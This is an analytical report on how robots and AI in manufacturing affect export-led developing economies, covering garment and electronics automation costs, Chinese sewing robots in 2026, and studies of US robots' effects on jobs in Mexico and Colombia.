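# Automation of manufacturing and the interest of export economies in slower or faster AI

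## Export-led growth and the wage advantage behind it

In export-led growth, a poor country becomes richer by making factory goods for buyers abroad. It begins with simple products such as clothing, sells them cheaply because its workers earn little, and spends part of the proceeds on machinery and on learning to make harder things. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all grew this way, as has Vietnam more recently. An export economy is a country whose growth depends heavily on selling manufactured goods abroad. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to such countries because machines can undercut their first advantage, cheap labor.

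*Industrial Development*, a review of the research by Amodio, Poschke and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons why manufacturing suits a latecomer. Factories can ship their goods anywhere, so a small home market does not limit their sales. And a latecomer can copy machines and methods that richer countries have already paid to develop.

South Korea's output per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025). These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the rise, but by 2022 the country had caught up with British incomes. Textiles led in the 1960s, followed by heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. The state set up an agency in 1962 to find foreign buyers, let exporters import their materials tariff-free, and in the 1970s steered subsidized foreign credit to shipbuilding,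 chemicals, machinery and electronics.

Economists still dispute how much of the growth came from these policies. The sectors that got cheap credit kept growing after the program ended in 1979, but in Choi and Levchenko's model, as summarized by Amodio and colleagues, the program raised national welfare by only 3 to 4%. The evidence that trade itself contributed is stronger. When Uy and colleagues simulated Korea from 1971 to 2005 with the same productivity growth but no trade, the simulation did not reproduce the observed rise in factory employment.

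Korea gained more than wages from its exports. A poor country has to buy its machinery abroad and pay in foreign currency, which exports earn. Korea borrowed to import machinery in the 1960s and later repaid its lenders out of export surpluses. Assembly-line workers also learn precision work and supervisors learn quality control, and they take those skills with them when they change employers or start firms. Factories can also hire people straight off the farm, with little schooling, and make them far more productive than they were on a small plot. But export jobs can draw students out of school. In Mexico between 1986 and 2000, roughly one student left school for every 25 new jobs in export factories, because the jobs paid better than staying in class.

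### Unit labor cost and comparative advantage

Low wages do not win orders by themselves. The labor cost of a shirt depends on the wage and on how many shirts a worker makes, and unit labor cost combines the two:

unit labor cost = wage ÷ output per worker

Take two invented countries that can each make shirts and tea.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| Shirts per worker per hour | 2 | 8 |
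| Labor cost of one shirt | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Tea per worker per hour | 10 kg | 20 kg |
| Labor cost of one kg of tea | $0.16 | $0.20 |

Suppose Country A pays garment workers $1.60 an hour and Country B pays $4.00, but workers in Country A sew 2 shirts an hour while those in Country B sew 8. Labor then costs $0.80 per shirt in Country A and $0.50 in Country B, so the order goes to Country B. To win it, Country A would have to cut wages below $1.00 an hour or raise output above 3.2 shirts an hour.

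Country A still exports tea, although its workers are less productive than Country B's at both sewing and picking tea. In tea they are half as productive, and their lower wages more than make up for the difference. Country A has a comparative advantage in tea, meaning that tea is the good in which its productivity disadvantage is smallest. That advantage can shift to shirts if Country A's sewing improves much faster than its tea picking. Successful industrializers go through such shifts repeatedly.

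In 2010, the average annual factory wage was $2,854 in Kenya and $4,770 in China, according to *Can Africa compete with China in manufacturing?* by Golub, Ceglowski and colleagues. But Kenya's labor cost per unit of output was 1.2 to 2.0 times China's, depending on how output is converted into comparable units. At the upper estimate, a Kenyan factory worker produced about 30 percent of what a Chinese one did. Ethiopia's average wage was $807 and its unit labor cost was equal to China's or well below it, but frequent power cuts, poor roads and slow ports hampered its exporters. *The Role of Unit Labor Costs in African Manufacturing Investment*, which covers 79 countries between 1990 and 2015, reports a weaker link between unit labor costs and exports in Africa than in other developing regions.

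Golub and colleagues focus on labor because machines, cloth and fuel are traded across borders and so cost roughly the same everywhere. Workers mostly stay put, so labor is the main cost that differs by place. When a machine takes over a step of production, a poor country therefore loses its cost advantage in that step.

### Value chains, and industries that move on

A country can now export without knowing how to make a whole product. In a global value chain, firms split the production of one good into stages and carry them out in several countries. Offshoring moves a stage, or a whole product, to another country, usually a cheaper one, and reshoring brings it back. Stapleton (2019), in *Automation, Global Value Chains and Development*, dates the start of this back-and-forth trade in parts to about 1985, first between the United States, Germany and Japan and their cheaper neighbors. The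 paper attributes its spread to falling trade barriers and better communications.

The countries that joined these chains did well. Of the 1.2 billion people who escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015, 93% lived in seven countries that had become deeply involved in value chains: China, India, South Korea, Mexico, Poland, Indonesia and Thailand. Trade was not the only cause, as Stapleton says, and China alone accounts for 64 of the 93 percentage points. Developing Asia's share of value chain trade rose from 9% in 2000 to 18% in 2023, according to Daily FT's *ADB says global value chains boost regional growth* (2026), a report on Asian Development Bank figures.

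A country that joins a supply chain at only one stage earns its domestic value added, the part of the export's price that stays at home, and at the assembly stage that part can be small. Much of China's early export boom consisted of assembling duty-free imported parts, and the firms that did this captured less value than ordinary exporters.

Export success also raises wages. In China, factory productivity grew 11.7% a year between 2000 and 2010, while real factory wages grew 12.9% a year and the currency strengthened. Economists had long expected that as a country's wages rose, its simplest industries would move to the next poorer country, which would then develop in the same way. They call this pattern "flying geese", and its best examples are in East Asia. In 2011 the economist Justin Lin wrote that 85 million factory jobs might move from China to poorer countries.

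Chinese factory wages tripled between 2005 and 2016, yet by 2019 China had kept its labor-intensive exports and even expanded them while also entering more advanced industries. Some factories moved, but to poorer provinces inland. Two surveys that Stapleton cites found that Chinese firms facing higher wages mostly upgraded their equipment instead of relocating. The surveys could reach only firms that were still in China, so they probably understate how many left. Still, China's suppliers, ports and trained technicians give firms reasons besides wages to stay. Clothing and textiles have since opened up somewhat to newcomers, but Goldberg and Ruta (2026), in *The Narrowing Path*, doubt that today's poor countries can repeat what South Korea and China did.

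### Premature deindustrialization

Manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises as a country leaves farming and falls as it grows rich and turns to services. Dani Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, showed that this peak has become lower and now comes earlier. He estimated the peak separately for the years before and after 1990, using data on 42 countries from about 1950 to the early 2010s.

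| Peak of manufacturing | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of employment | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that peak | $12,088 | $4,447 |
| Share of output, at constant prices | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that peak | $49,021 | $22,026 |

Manufacturing's peak share of employment fell by less than three percentage points, but the income at which countries reach that peak fell by almost two thirds (in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries). The change in income level at the peak does more harm, because countries now start losing factory work while they are still poor. Rodrik called this premature deindustrialization, a term he took from earlier writers.

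His explanation turns on whether a country sets prices or takes them. In a large rich economy, faster productivity growth in factories makes their goods cheaper, people do not buy enough more to keep everyone busy, and workers leave for services. A small open economy sells at world prices, so better factories should *add* factory jobs. In Rodrik's model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country moves in the same direction as

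p + m − n

where p is the growth rate of the world price of factory goods relative to other goods, m is productivity growth in the country's factories, and n is productivity growth in the rest of its economy. Suppose m is 4% and n is 2%, but world prices fall by 3%. The sum is −1, and the share of factory jobs shrinks even though the factories improve twice as fast as everything else. In this way developing countries that opened to trade could import deindustrialization from the rich ones.

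For export economies, the regional pattern matters most. Latin America did worst, while Asia and countries that specialized in manufactured exports largely escaped, at least in output. It is less certain that their jobs were also protected, because that result appears in the sample of 42 countries but not in a larger one.

Later research supports the broad finding but complicates it. Amodio and colleagues define industry broadly, including construction, mining and utilities, and find that its share of employment peaked at 40 to 50% in the United States and Western Europe, about 35% in Japan and China, and under 25% in Bangladesh, Ghana and Thailand. They also review competing explanations, including slow productivity growth in farming. By contrast, *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, which covers 51 economies from 1990 to 2018, reports a manufacturing recovery in several middle-income countries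 since the 2000s and industrialization in many poor ones. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, the job growth seems to come from unregistered firms, and small informal workshops are unlikely to export.

Whether Asia is deindustrializing prematurely remains disputed. León-Ledesma (2026), in *Structural Transformation and Productivity in Asia*, sees no sign of it, because industry's share has not fallen as incomes rose. The World Bank's *East Asia and Pacific Economic Update, April 2026* (2026) describes workers leaving farms for low-productivity services instead of factories. These accounts can both be true if industry keeps its share while services take in most of the workers leaving farms. Adigun (2026), in *UNCTAD flags premature deindustrialization risk across least developed countries*, reports that the United Nations' trade and development body is more worried about the poorest countries,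 many of which it believes are already deindustrializing.

All of this began before modern AI. Rodrik's data end about a decade before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the causes he proposed were globalization and older labor-saving machinery. Any estimate of AI's effect on export economies therefore has to start from a trend that was already hurting many of them.

### Three kinds of automation, two kinds of speed

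Automation includes machines with very different effects on exporters. Industrial robots, the established kind, weld, paint and pack, mostly in large, high-volume plants. Stapleton describes them as so inflexible that a firm can seldom change its products or process after installing them. But a typical spot-welding robot cost about a quarter as much in 2015 as in 1993, in real terms.

Generative AI produces text, images and code. It affects office work first, including the call centers and back offices that some developing countries run for foreign clients as another route to growth. Physical AI perceives and acts in the material world, mainly through robots, and could in time do the varied handling work that fixed robots cannot. AI increasingly controls factory robots (Tritsaris, 2025, *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*), so the line between physical AI and older machines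 is blurring. Generative and physical AI need not advance together. It has long been easier to make computers reason abstractly than to give them a toddler's manual skills, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

The frontier pace is how fast the most capable AI systems improve, which a few firms and states determine. The adoption pace is how fast firms in a given country put AI and robots to use. McKinsey found that 25 earlier technologies took between eight and 28 years to go from first sale to widest use. AI may spread faster, but adoption will probably still lag behind the frontier, and the lag will differ from country to country. A shirt exporter has to watch adoption in the countries that buy its shirts, in rival exporting countries and in its own factories. Its government can directly influence only the last of these.

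Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and oversight can catch up. Robots already on the market would continue to spread under pacing. An export economy could therefore want slower frontier development and faster adoption at home, or the reverse, without contradicting itself.

Which export economies would gain from faster AI, whether in frontier development or in factory use, and which would lose? Do their governments' published AI strategies and positions in international talks match those interests?

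## When a machine is cheaper than a low-wage worker abroad

A brand that sells shirts in Europe or the United States can have people sew them in a low-wage country, or it can have a machine make them near its customers. A shirt sewn abroad costs the brand

wage × hours per shirt + freight + tariff + cost of delay

and a shirt made by a machine near the buyer costs

(yearly cost of the machine + upkeep + staff) ÷ shirts made per year

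Neither line includes cloth, which both shirts need. Delay costs money because goods sent by sea take weeks to arrive, so the brand has to order before it knows what will sell, and it marks down or throws away what doesn't. *Reducing the environmental footprint of cotton T-shirt production*, a 2026 study, models fifteen ways of supplying the European and American markets. In its models, a T-shirt's carbon footprint drops from 5.5–7.1 kg in today's supply chains to 1.5–3.8 kg with robots, partly because brands overproduce less.

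The break-even wage is the foreign wage at which hand production abroad costs the same as machine production near the buyer. Setting the two lines equal and solving for the wage gives

break-even wage = (machine cost per shirt − freight − tariff − cost of delay) ÷ hours per shirt

If workers abroad earn less than this, hand production is cheaper.

In a hypothetical example that ignores delay, a shirt takes half an hour to sew by hand abroad at $1.20 an hour and $0.30 to ship, so it costs $0.90. A robot cell near the buyer (one or two robots plus the machines they feed) costs $120,000 a year, including staff and upkeep, and makes 100,000 shirts, so each costs $1.20. The foreign workers keep the order because they earn less than the break-even wage of ($1.20 − $0.30) ÷ 0.5, or $1.80 an hour.

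| Invented example | By hand abroad | By robot near the buyer | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.90 | $1.20 | $1.80 |
| With a $1.20 tariff | $2.10 | $1.20 | below zero |
| With the cell's output doubled, no tariff | $0.90 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

A $1.20 tariff would make the robot cell cheaper even if the workers abroad were unpaid. Doubling the cell's output would also make it cheaper, without any tariff, because the same $120,000 would pay for 200,000 shirts. The break-even wage would fall to $0.60, half of what the workers earn. A robot's speed and running hours therefore matter as much as its price.

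Better robots would undercut exporters at different times. Suppose three countries each need half an hour of labor per shirt and pay the same freight, but their hourly wages are $3.00, $1.20 and $0.60. As the cell's yearly output rises, it becomes cheaper than the $3.00 country at about 67,000 shirts, the $1.20 country at about 133,000 and the $0.60 country at 200,000. Middle-income exporters would lose orders first, unless their workers are fast enough to make up for their higher wages.

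### What a tariff changes

In the example, any tariff above $0.30 a shirt makes the robot cheaper than the hand-sewn import. But a brand facing a tariff on one country can buy from another. An exporter that pays $1.70 an hour and faces no tariff delivers the shirt for $1.15, which is less than the robot's $1.20. Tariffs on imported cloth or on the robots help exporters, since they raise costs at the factory near the buyer.

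The brand also has to believe that the tariff will last. With the $1.20 tariff, the robot saves $0.90 a shirt. If a later government drops the tariff, the robot costs $0.30 a shirt more than hand sewing. A brand that commits to the robot for its whole life saves money overall if the tariff lasts more than a quarter of that time. With a $0.50 tariff, the tariff would have to last more than 60% of that time.

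There is little evidence so far that tariffs have moved sewing to machines. Specialty Fabrics Review's *Automated textile manufacturing without sewing* (2026) reports that CreateMe, an American company that glues clothes together instead of stitching them, received inquiries after the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025. Those inquiries were about soft parts for cars, and they were not orders.

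Under rules from 1941, the US Department of Defense must buy uniforms made in the United States, whatever foreign ones cost. This stronger form of protection has had a clearer effect. The department gave more than $1 million to SoftWear Automation, which develops sewing robots, and a uniform maker ran a pilot with SoftWear's rival Sewbo. *Robotics and reshoring*, a 2020 study for the International Labour Organization by Bárcia de Mattos, Dasgupta and colleagues, describes both cases.

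### Putting the robot in the exporting country

So far the robot has stood near the buyer, but a factory in the exporting country can buy the same one. It then still pays freight and any tariff, but it pays its technicians less. The robot belongs in the exporting country if

saving on staff per shirt > freight + tariff + cost of delay

Suppose half of the invented cell's $120,000 a year pays for staff, and the same staff cost $12,000 in the exporting country. The cell costs $72,000 a year there. Hand sewing abroad is cheapest below 120,000 shirts a year, and the robot abroad is cheapest between 120,000 and 160,000. Above 160,000, the robot near the buyer is cheapest, because freight at $0.30 a shirt costs more than the $48,000 saved on staff abroad. In this example, the exporter's own factories automate before production moves away.

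The location of suppliers can greatly lengthen that middle stage. If the cloth comes from the exporter's region and costs $0.20 a shirt to ship, a factory near the buyer saves only $0.10 a shirt in freight, and the robot abroad stays cheapest up to 480,000 shirts. A $1.20 tariff removes the middle stage.

Adidas opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Germany and the United States to make running shoes close to customers, and the first shoes went on sale in 2016. In November 2019 it announced that it would close both and move the technology to Asia, where most of its suppliers were and where factories could make a wider range of shoes. Nike also wanted production closer to American customers, but it was reportedly installing about a dozen robotic hands for shoe parts in China and Mexico, not in the United States. In December 2026 a Chinese maker of sewing robots was exporting them to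 Vietnam, Thailand and Uzbekistan, according to the newspaper report *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效* (朱, 贺 and 许, 2026).

Low wages also slow automation. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could economically take over a sizable part of each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. For tasks the model rated automatable in the United States, 43% of its judgments for low-income economies were "no". Physical automation made up about 5% of automatable tasks in poor countries and 25% in rich ones. These are a model's ratings, not observations of factories, but they improved predictions of how advanced firms' technology was in 11 of 12 countries held back for testing.

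Exporters can also use AI to make hand production cheaper. Jack Technology, a Chinese sewing-machine maker, has a machine that adjusts its own settings and shortens the training of new workers. 第一财经's *杰克科技：首款AI缝纫机目前月产能达2000台* (2026) puts production capacity at 2,000 a month. In the doubled-output example, cutting the time per shirt from 0.5 to 0.4 hours raises the break-even wage from $0.60 to $0.75. A country that pays $0.70 would then keep its orders, but one that pays $1.20 would still be above the break-even wage.

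### Why people still sew and assemble

Machines already do most of the work of making cloth, and in many factories they cut it too. Sewing machines are fast and precise, but people still pick up each limp piece from a stack, smooth it, line it up with another and guide both under the needle. These steps are hard to automate because cloth changes shape when touched, silk behaves differently from denim, and every style comes in many sizes. With fast fashion, the styles also change constantly.

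Engineers have tried several ways to deal with limp cloth. Sewbo stiffened the fabric with a chemical that washes out afterwards. This turned sewing into ordinary assembly, but the method could not be used on waterproof fabric or anything that water damages. SoftWear Automation steered cloth through the machine with cameras that count its threads. The Italian firm MAICA left the handling to workers and automated the steps around them, and its equipment was in use at a shirt factory in Sri Lanka and another in Portugal.

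Electronics assembly is also hard to automate. Assembling a smartphone takes 70 to 80 handling steps, and people do 50 to 55 of them, according to industry figures cited in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026). Workers thread flexible cables through tight channels, press them into connectors with less than a millimeter to spare, and fit soft batteries and rubber seals into place. An automated line also needs four to eight weeks of reprogramming and checking for each new phone model, which can be a good part of the model's short life.

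Forecasters have often ignored the gap between what a machine could do and what a firm would pay for. A widely cited method from 2013 put sewing-machine operators' risk of automation within a decade or two at 89%, but it measured only technical possibility. In a 2018 McKinsey survey of clothing buyers, 82% expected simple garments to be fully automated by 2025, with 80% less labor. In 2026, the T-shirt study quoted earlier still described garment assembly as largely manual.

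Company claims need the same caution. Tianyuan Garments, a Chinese supplier to Adidas, planned an American T-shirt plant with 21 SoftWear lines, and its chairman spoke of 800,000 shirts a day. Bárcia de Mattos and colleagues calculated that, at the stated speed of one shirt every 22 seconds, 21 lines running day and night would make about 80,000 a day. Other published estimates ranged from 1.2 million to 23 million shirts a year. The company also planned to employ 400 people at the plant. Assuming each cost $40,000 a year, their pay would add about $0.70 to a shirt if the plant made 23 million a year and more than $13 if it made 1.2 million. A claim that such a plant can match Bangladeshi costs therefore can't be judged without knowing its actual output.

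TexData reported that in 2019 SoftWear offered its robots for rent from $5,000 a month, with a capacity of up to a million items a year. At full capacity, that rent comes to six cents an item. When the company later raised $20 million, Texintel's *Softwear Automation’s patented SEWBOT technology secures 20 million investment* still described it as progressing toward commercialization.

### Sewing robots in late 2026

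The most detailed prices and speeds now come from China. On October 28, 2026, Aitu, a subsidiary of Jack Technology, launched Aini, a sewing robot priced at 308,000 yuan (roughly $45,000). Aini picks up cut pieces, flattens them and feeds them to a sewing machine. Aitu trained its control model on about 100,000 hours of sewing data, according to the technology reporter 易 (2026) in *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人*. Nearly all the performance figures come from Aitu or its customers.

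The robot's speed has risen quickly. An early version shown in 2025 worked at 18–19% of a human's pace, and by August 2026 the company put it at 35–40%, according to 王 and 陆 (2026), in *机器人会“踩”缝纫机了 一台顶两三个人*. By November the figure at Peacebird, a fashion company in Ningbo, was 50–70%. In tests at another clothing maker, Chenfeng, it ranged from 40% to 96% across five steps such as collars, cuffs and buttons. These figures cover different tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but speed is clearly rising. Jack's chairman expects the robot to match human speed on some common production lines in the first half of 2027.

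Aini does the easy sewing steps. At Peacebird it makes cuffs, collars and the button strip down a shirt's front. *时装厂来了机器人裁缝* (叶, 2026) reports that the company classes more than 70% of sewing steps as simple and about 10%, such as fitting zippers, as the hardest. The robot still can't handle mesh, folded hems or three-dimensional seams. A model trained on shirts may not work on trousers, and technicians have to set up the machine and deal with its errors. Aitu's chief executive expects machines to handle most steps in about ten years.

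Headlines can make the automation of one sewing step look like the automation of a whole garment. 朱 and 贺 (2026) report in *智能缝制机器人“艾妮”进厂上班* that six Aini sewing robots in Ningbo process about 1,800 down jackets a day. A robot there takes a minute and a half to sew one cuff. At that speed, six robots would need 15 hours to sew both cuffs on 1,800 jackets, so the daily figure is consistent with the robots sewing only cuffs.

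Aitu has also shown a nearly complete line at the shirt manufacturer Shengtai. Seven Ainis, together with automatic cutting and delivery equipment, reduced the crew from 40 to 12, and the line makes 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day. The robots cost 2.2 million yuan at list price. At 5,126 yuan a month, the average Chinese factory wage for migrant workers, employing 28 fewer people saves 1.7 million yuan a year. Those savings would cover the price of the robots in a little over a year, but this leaves out the cost of the cutting and delivery equipment. That equipment must have replaced some of the workers, because the crew shrank by four workers per robot and Aitu claims that each robot replaces only two or three.

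Even an estimate of two or three workers per robot is generous. A robot that runs around the clock at 50–70% of human speed does 12 to 17 hours of human work a day, or one and a half to two eight-hour shifts. Counting only wages, it would pay for itself in roughly two and a half to three and a half years, compared with the one and a half to two that Aitu advertises. Savings on social insurance and recruitment would shorten that period, and repairs, technicians and idle time would lengthen it. Where a sewing worker costs 1,500 yuan a month (again an assumed figure), the robot would take almost seven years to pay for itself even if it replaced the claimed two and a half workers.

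Chinese firms also buy the robot because they can't find enough workers. Clothing firms there report being 20–30% short, and young people avoid the factories. A firm that can't fill a job compares the price of the robot with what a lost order is worth. Orders for the robots seem real but small. Besides the Shengtai and Peacebird lines, the Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2026) describes a robot-fed sewing machine at Chenfeng that has run steadily for seven months. Aitu opened a factory in November and plans a capacity of 10,000 robots a year once it adds a second line. If each robot replaced three workers, a full year's output would replace 30,000 people, in an industry that employs 150 million by the company's estimate. Jack told the stock exchange in October that its robots contribute a tiny share of revenue and profit and that larger-scale use is uncertain (每日经济新闻, *杰克科技：股票交易异常波动 机器人业务尚处早期阶段*,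 2026).

In the United States, CreateMe's glue-based system makes women's underwear from start to finish without human help, but its T-shirt system still needs operators at some points. The company says the system works 20 times faster than manual sewing and expects to match the cost of offshore production in 2027. Production of its first commercial men's T-shirt, made with the brand UNTUCKit, was to reach about 50,000 a year from the third quarter of 2026, according to Textalks. That is less than two months' output of the Shengtai line.

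### Robot hands and humanoids

Aitu calls Aini a humanoid, but it rolls on wheels and grips with two or three fingers. The company bought a pair of dexterous hands from a leading brand to play rock-paper-scissors with visitors at a trade fair, and they broke within a day. Aitu estimates that adding such hands and legs would at least double the robot's cost. It also tried working with general-purpose robot makers and concluded that their machines were still far from what sewing requires.

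Humanoids that can work in industry usually sell for 500,000 to 600,000 yuan or more, 易 reports, or eight to ten years of a Chinese factory worker's wages. In factories, they mostly handle rigid objects. BMW has used the Figure 02 robot in an American plant to pick up and place sheet-metal parts. Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, tested eight robots from the Chinese firm Agibot on tablet inspection in Nanchang for 64 hours over six days. The Chinese government wants 10,000 AI-powered robots in commercial settings during 2026, according to Greeven's *‘China shock 3.0’ is coming. And it’ll be AI-powered robots* (2026). Meeting that target would show that firms will install the robots, but not that the robots cost less than workers.

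### Will factories move suddenly?

Fang and colleagues, who all have ties to the company LeTau Robotics, argue that gradual progress in robots will produce an abrupt change in where factories stand. They score robots between 0 and 1 on four abilities:

- *Dexterity* is the share of an industry's handling tasks, weighted by value, that robots can do.
- *Generalization* is the chance that a robot succeeds at a new version of a task after a few demonstrations.
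- *Reliability* is the chance that it gets through a shift without human help.
- *Touch and vision* is the share of delicate handling and inspection that it can do by combining the two senses.

In their model, a firm choosing a site gives each kind of cost a weight, and the weight of labor is

starting weight × (1 − dexterity × reliability × h)

where h, also between 0 and 1, combines the other two abilities. As robots improve, labor counts for less, until closeness to customers counts for more and factories leave low-wage countries. They add two further thresholds. Once a robot can switch products cheaply, a small factory serving one city can compete with a giant plant. And once no one needs to be on site, a factory can go wherever there is energy. For consumer electronics they put dexterity at 0.70 today and the tipping point near 0.92, with generalization rising from 0.30 to 0.70 and reliability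 from 0.99 to above 0.995. They expect electronics to cross it in five to eight years.

None of this rests on a dataset of factories or robots.

| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| People do 50–55 of 70–80 steps in phone assembly | Industry figures that the authors cite |
| A 50-station line completes a cycle without a failure 61% of the time at reliability 0.99 and 95% at 0.999 | Arithmetic on assumed reliability |
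| Today's scores and the tipping points | The authors' own estimates |
| Cheap labor loses its pull as robots improve | The model, by construction |
| Factories disperse abruptly worldwide | A conjecture |
| Five to eight years for electronics | The authors' reading of technical trends |

The arithmetic in the second row is correct. Small error rates matter because they compound across steps. In Aini's tests at Chenfeng, the success rate was 90–96%. If that rate holds for each of the five steps separately, only 59–82% of shirts get through all five without help.

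But the paper defines reliability per shift and then calculates with it per operation, and the two are very different. If each station on the 50-station line repeats its task every 30 seconds, it performs 960 operations in an eight-hour shift. At a reliability of 0.9999 per operation, which the paper considers good enough for remote supervision, the line still stops about five times a shift. Each station has only a 91% chance of finishing a shift without help, which is below the paper's tipping point for electronics.

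The paper also uses its dexterity score inconsistently. It defines the score by the value of tasks, but treats it as a share of steps when it concludes that people would do about 6 of 75 steps at a score of 0.92. Counted by steps, machines now do only about a third of phone assembly. Today's score of 0.70 would be right on this measure only if robots could already do some 30 of the steps that people still perform, which the paper describes as hard. The tipping point is probably much further away than the scores suggest.

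The abrupt shift is the most important claim for export economies, but the model doesn't establish it. The weight of labor declines smoothly in the formula, though a single factory's best location can still flip at one point, as it does for the invented shirt when the cell's output passes 133,000. But products differ in freight, hours and difficulty, and countries differ in wages, so each combination flips at a different point, and together the flips look like a gradual shift. The shift would be abrupt only if one advance, such as a gripper that handles any fabric, made many products automatable in the same few years. Fang and colleagues concede that their thresholds are rough estimates and that real economies depend on their history in ways the model ignores.

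One part of their argument does fit the evidence. A factory that automates 70% of its tasks still needs workers for the rest, and those workers need housing and transport, so the factory has little reason to leave the places where workers live. The Shengtai line has 70% fewer people but still needs 12. Their emphasis on switching between products also fits, since Aitu describes this as its main obstacle and it was one of Adidas's reasons for closing the Speedfactories.

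The forecast that phone assembly would move to regional hubs close to customers and chip plants is less convincing, because customers and chip plants are often far apart. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the most advanced chips, and much of the rest of a phone also comes from East Asia. By the same logic, a good deal of assembly could stay in East Asia after wages stop mattering.

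## What robots in rich countries did to exporters' trade and jobs

American firms installed about 234,000 industrial robots between 1993 and 2015, and European and Japanese firms also bought them in large numbers. Some economists have found that the countries supplying these firms lost trade and jobs, while others have found gains. Much of the difference seems to come from what each country sold. Robots competed with suppliers of finished goods, while some suppliers of parts received more orders.

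### Substitution and expansion

A robot in a rich country can hurt a foreign supplier by taking over work that the supplier's employees used to do (the substitution effect). The robot also lowers its owner's costs, so the owner can cut prices, sell more and order more of whatever it still buys abroad (the expansion effect).

If robots take over a share s of the imported work in each product, and the firm's output grows by a share g, its demand for imported work becomes

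(1 − s) × (1 + g)

times what it was before. The supplier comes out even when g = s ÷ (1 − s). Suppose a maker of washing machines buys its parts abroad and then has robots make a fifth of them at home. Its output has to grow by 25% before its foreign suppliers are as busy as they were. If robots take over half of the imported work, output has to double. At 80%, it has to reach five times its old level.

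How much output grows depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If each 1% price cut raises sales by 6%, a cut of just under 4% raises output by 25%. If it raises sales by only 2%, the price has to fall by about 11%. A single firm's sales respond strongly to its price because it can win customers from its rivals. When a whole industry cuts prices at once, its sales respond less because it has fewer rivals to win customers from.

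Robots can also replace the rich country's own workers, in which case s is zero and the foreign supplier can only gain. A car plant that replaces its own welders still needs the same amount of imported wiring per car, and more in total if it sells more cars.

### How researchers isolate the effect of robots

Simply comparing the number of robots with the number of jobs can mislead. If wages rise in Mexico, American firms may buy robots while Mexican factories shed workers, and the robots will look like the cause of job losses that came from higher wages. A boom in car sales can instead hide the harm robots do to Mexican jobs, because carmakers buy more robots and more Mexican parts at the same time. Researchers therefore look for a variable, called an instrument, that captures changes in robot use unrelated to the exporting country.

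Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, divided Mexico into 1,805 local labor markets, areas within which people commute to work. The study focuses on maquiladoras, export plants that import parts duty-free, assemble them and ship the goods back, mostly to the United States. For each industry, an area's exposure to American robots is

share of the area's workers in the industry's export plants × (new US robots in the industry × imports from Mexico as a share of US output) ÷ workers in all of Mexico's export plants in the industry

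and Faber adds up the industries. Suppose American plants in one industry add 50,000 robots, imports from Mexico equal 4% of the industry's American output, and Mexico's export plants in the industry employ 100,000 people. Then 2,000 robots compete with those 100,000 workers, or 20 for every 1,000. In a town where a tenth of all workers have jobs in these plants, exposure is 2 robots per 1,000 workers.

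To build the instrument, Faber replaced the American robots in the formula with robots in the same industries in nine European countries. When welding robots become cheaper or better, carmakers on both continents buy more of them. But European carmakers have little reason to consider the job market in a Mexican town, because Mexico sells little to Europe. So the part of American robot buying that moves with European buying mostly reflects changes in robots' price and quality. Faber also replaced Mexico's share of the American market with each industry's general reliance on imported parts.

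The method fails if another shock hit the same industries on both continents in the same years. Chinese competition is the obvious candidate, so Faber controlled for it, along with computerization and the tariff cuts of the 1994 North American trade agreement.

### Losses in Mexico, Colombia and China

Each additional American robot per 1,000 local workers lowered employment-rate growth by 0.58 percentage points a decade. The town in the example would lose about 1.2 points. Most Mexican areas had no direct losses, because only 251 of the 1,805 had maquiladora jobs in 1990. Faber estimates that Mexico lost about 270,000 jobs over 25 years, slightly more than one for each robot in the United States.

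The entire effect came after 2000, when robots became better and more numerous. Machine operators with little schooling lost the most. Exports and the number of export plants fell by similar proportions, as one would expect if the harm came through trade. Jobs had not been growing more slowly in the exposed areas between 1970 and 1990, before the robots arrived. The result also held when Faber dropped each industry in turn.

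The national total is less certain than the comparison between areas. A comparison of areas can't measure a benefit that all of them share, such as cheaper goods, and Faber's total assumes that such benefits were small. American robot data also lack an industry breakdown before 2004, so Faber filled in the earlier years from the later ones. The 270,000 figure includes jobs that never came to Mexico as well as jobs that left.

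Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, also studied Mexican areas, from 2004 to 2014. One more robot per 1,000 American workers lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent, and the actual increase was about half a robot per 1,000 workers. Yet they found no effect on overall wage employment. Factory jobs fell in areas that specialized in work robots can do and rose elsewhere. If workers or orders moved between areas, Faber's method would count all the losses but miss some of the gains.

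Colombia is a cleaner test in one respect. It had only 124 robots of its own in 2016, so any effect of robots on its jobs had to come from abroad. Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, matched American robot data to Colombian social security records for 2011 to 2016. Each new American robot was associated with the loss of roughly one formal job in Colombia, or between 63,000 and 100,000 jobs for 70,000 new robots. The losses were larger in places that had exported more to the United States.

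That estimate is hard to take at face value. Mexico exports many times as much to the United States as Colombia does, and a much larger share of those exports is manufactured. A robot in the United States should therefore eliminate far fewer jobs in Colombia than in Mexico, but the estimated job losses per robot are about the same.

The same project's later results are milder. Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, followed 2.9 million Colombian workers from 2009 to 2016. Those in industries more exposed to American robots earned about 1.4% less over the period, but they did not spend fewer years in work. People who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss, and people who changed industry did worst. Because the study follows people who already had formal jobs, it can miss people exporters never hired. Both hiring and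 departures fell in the exposed industries.

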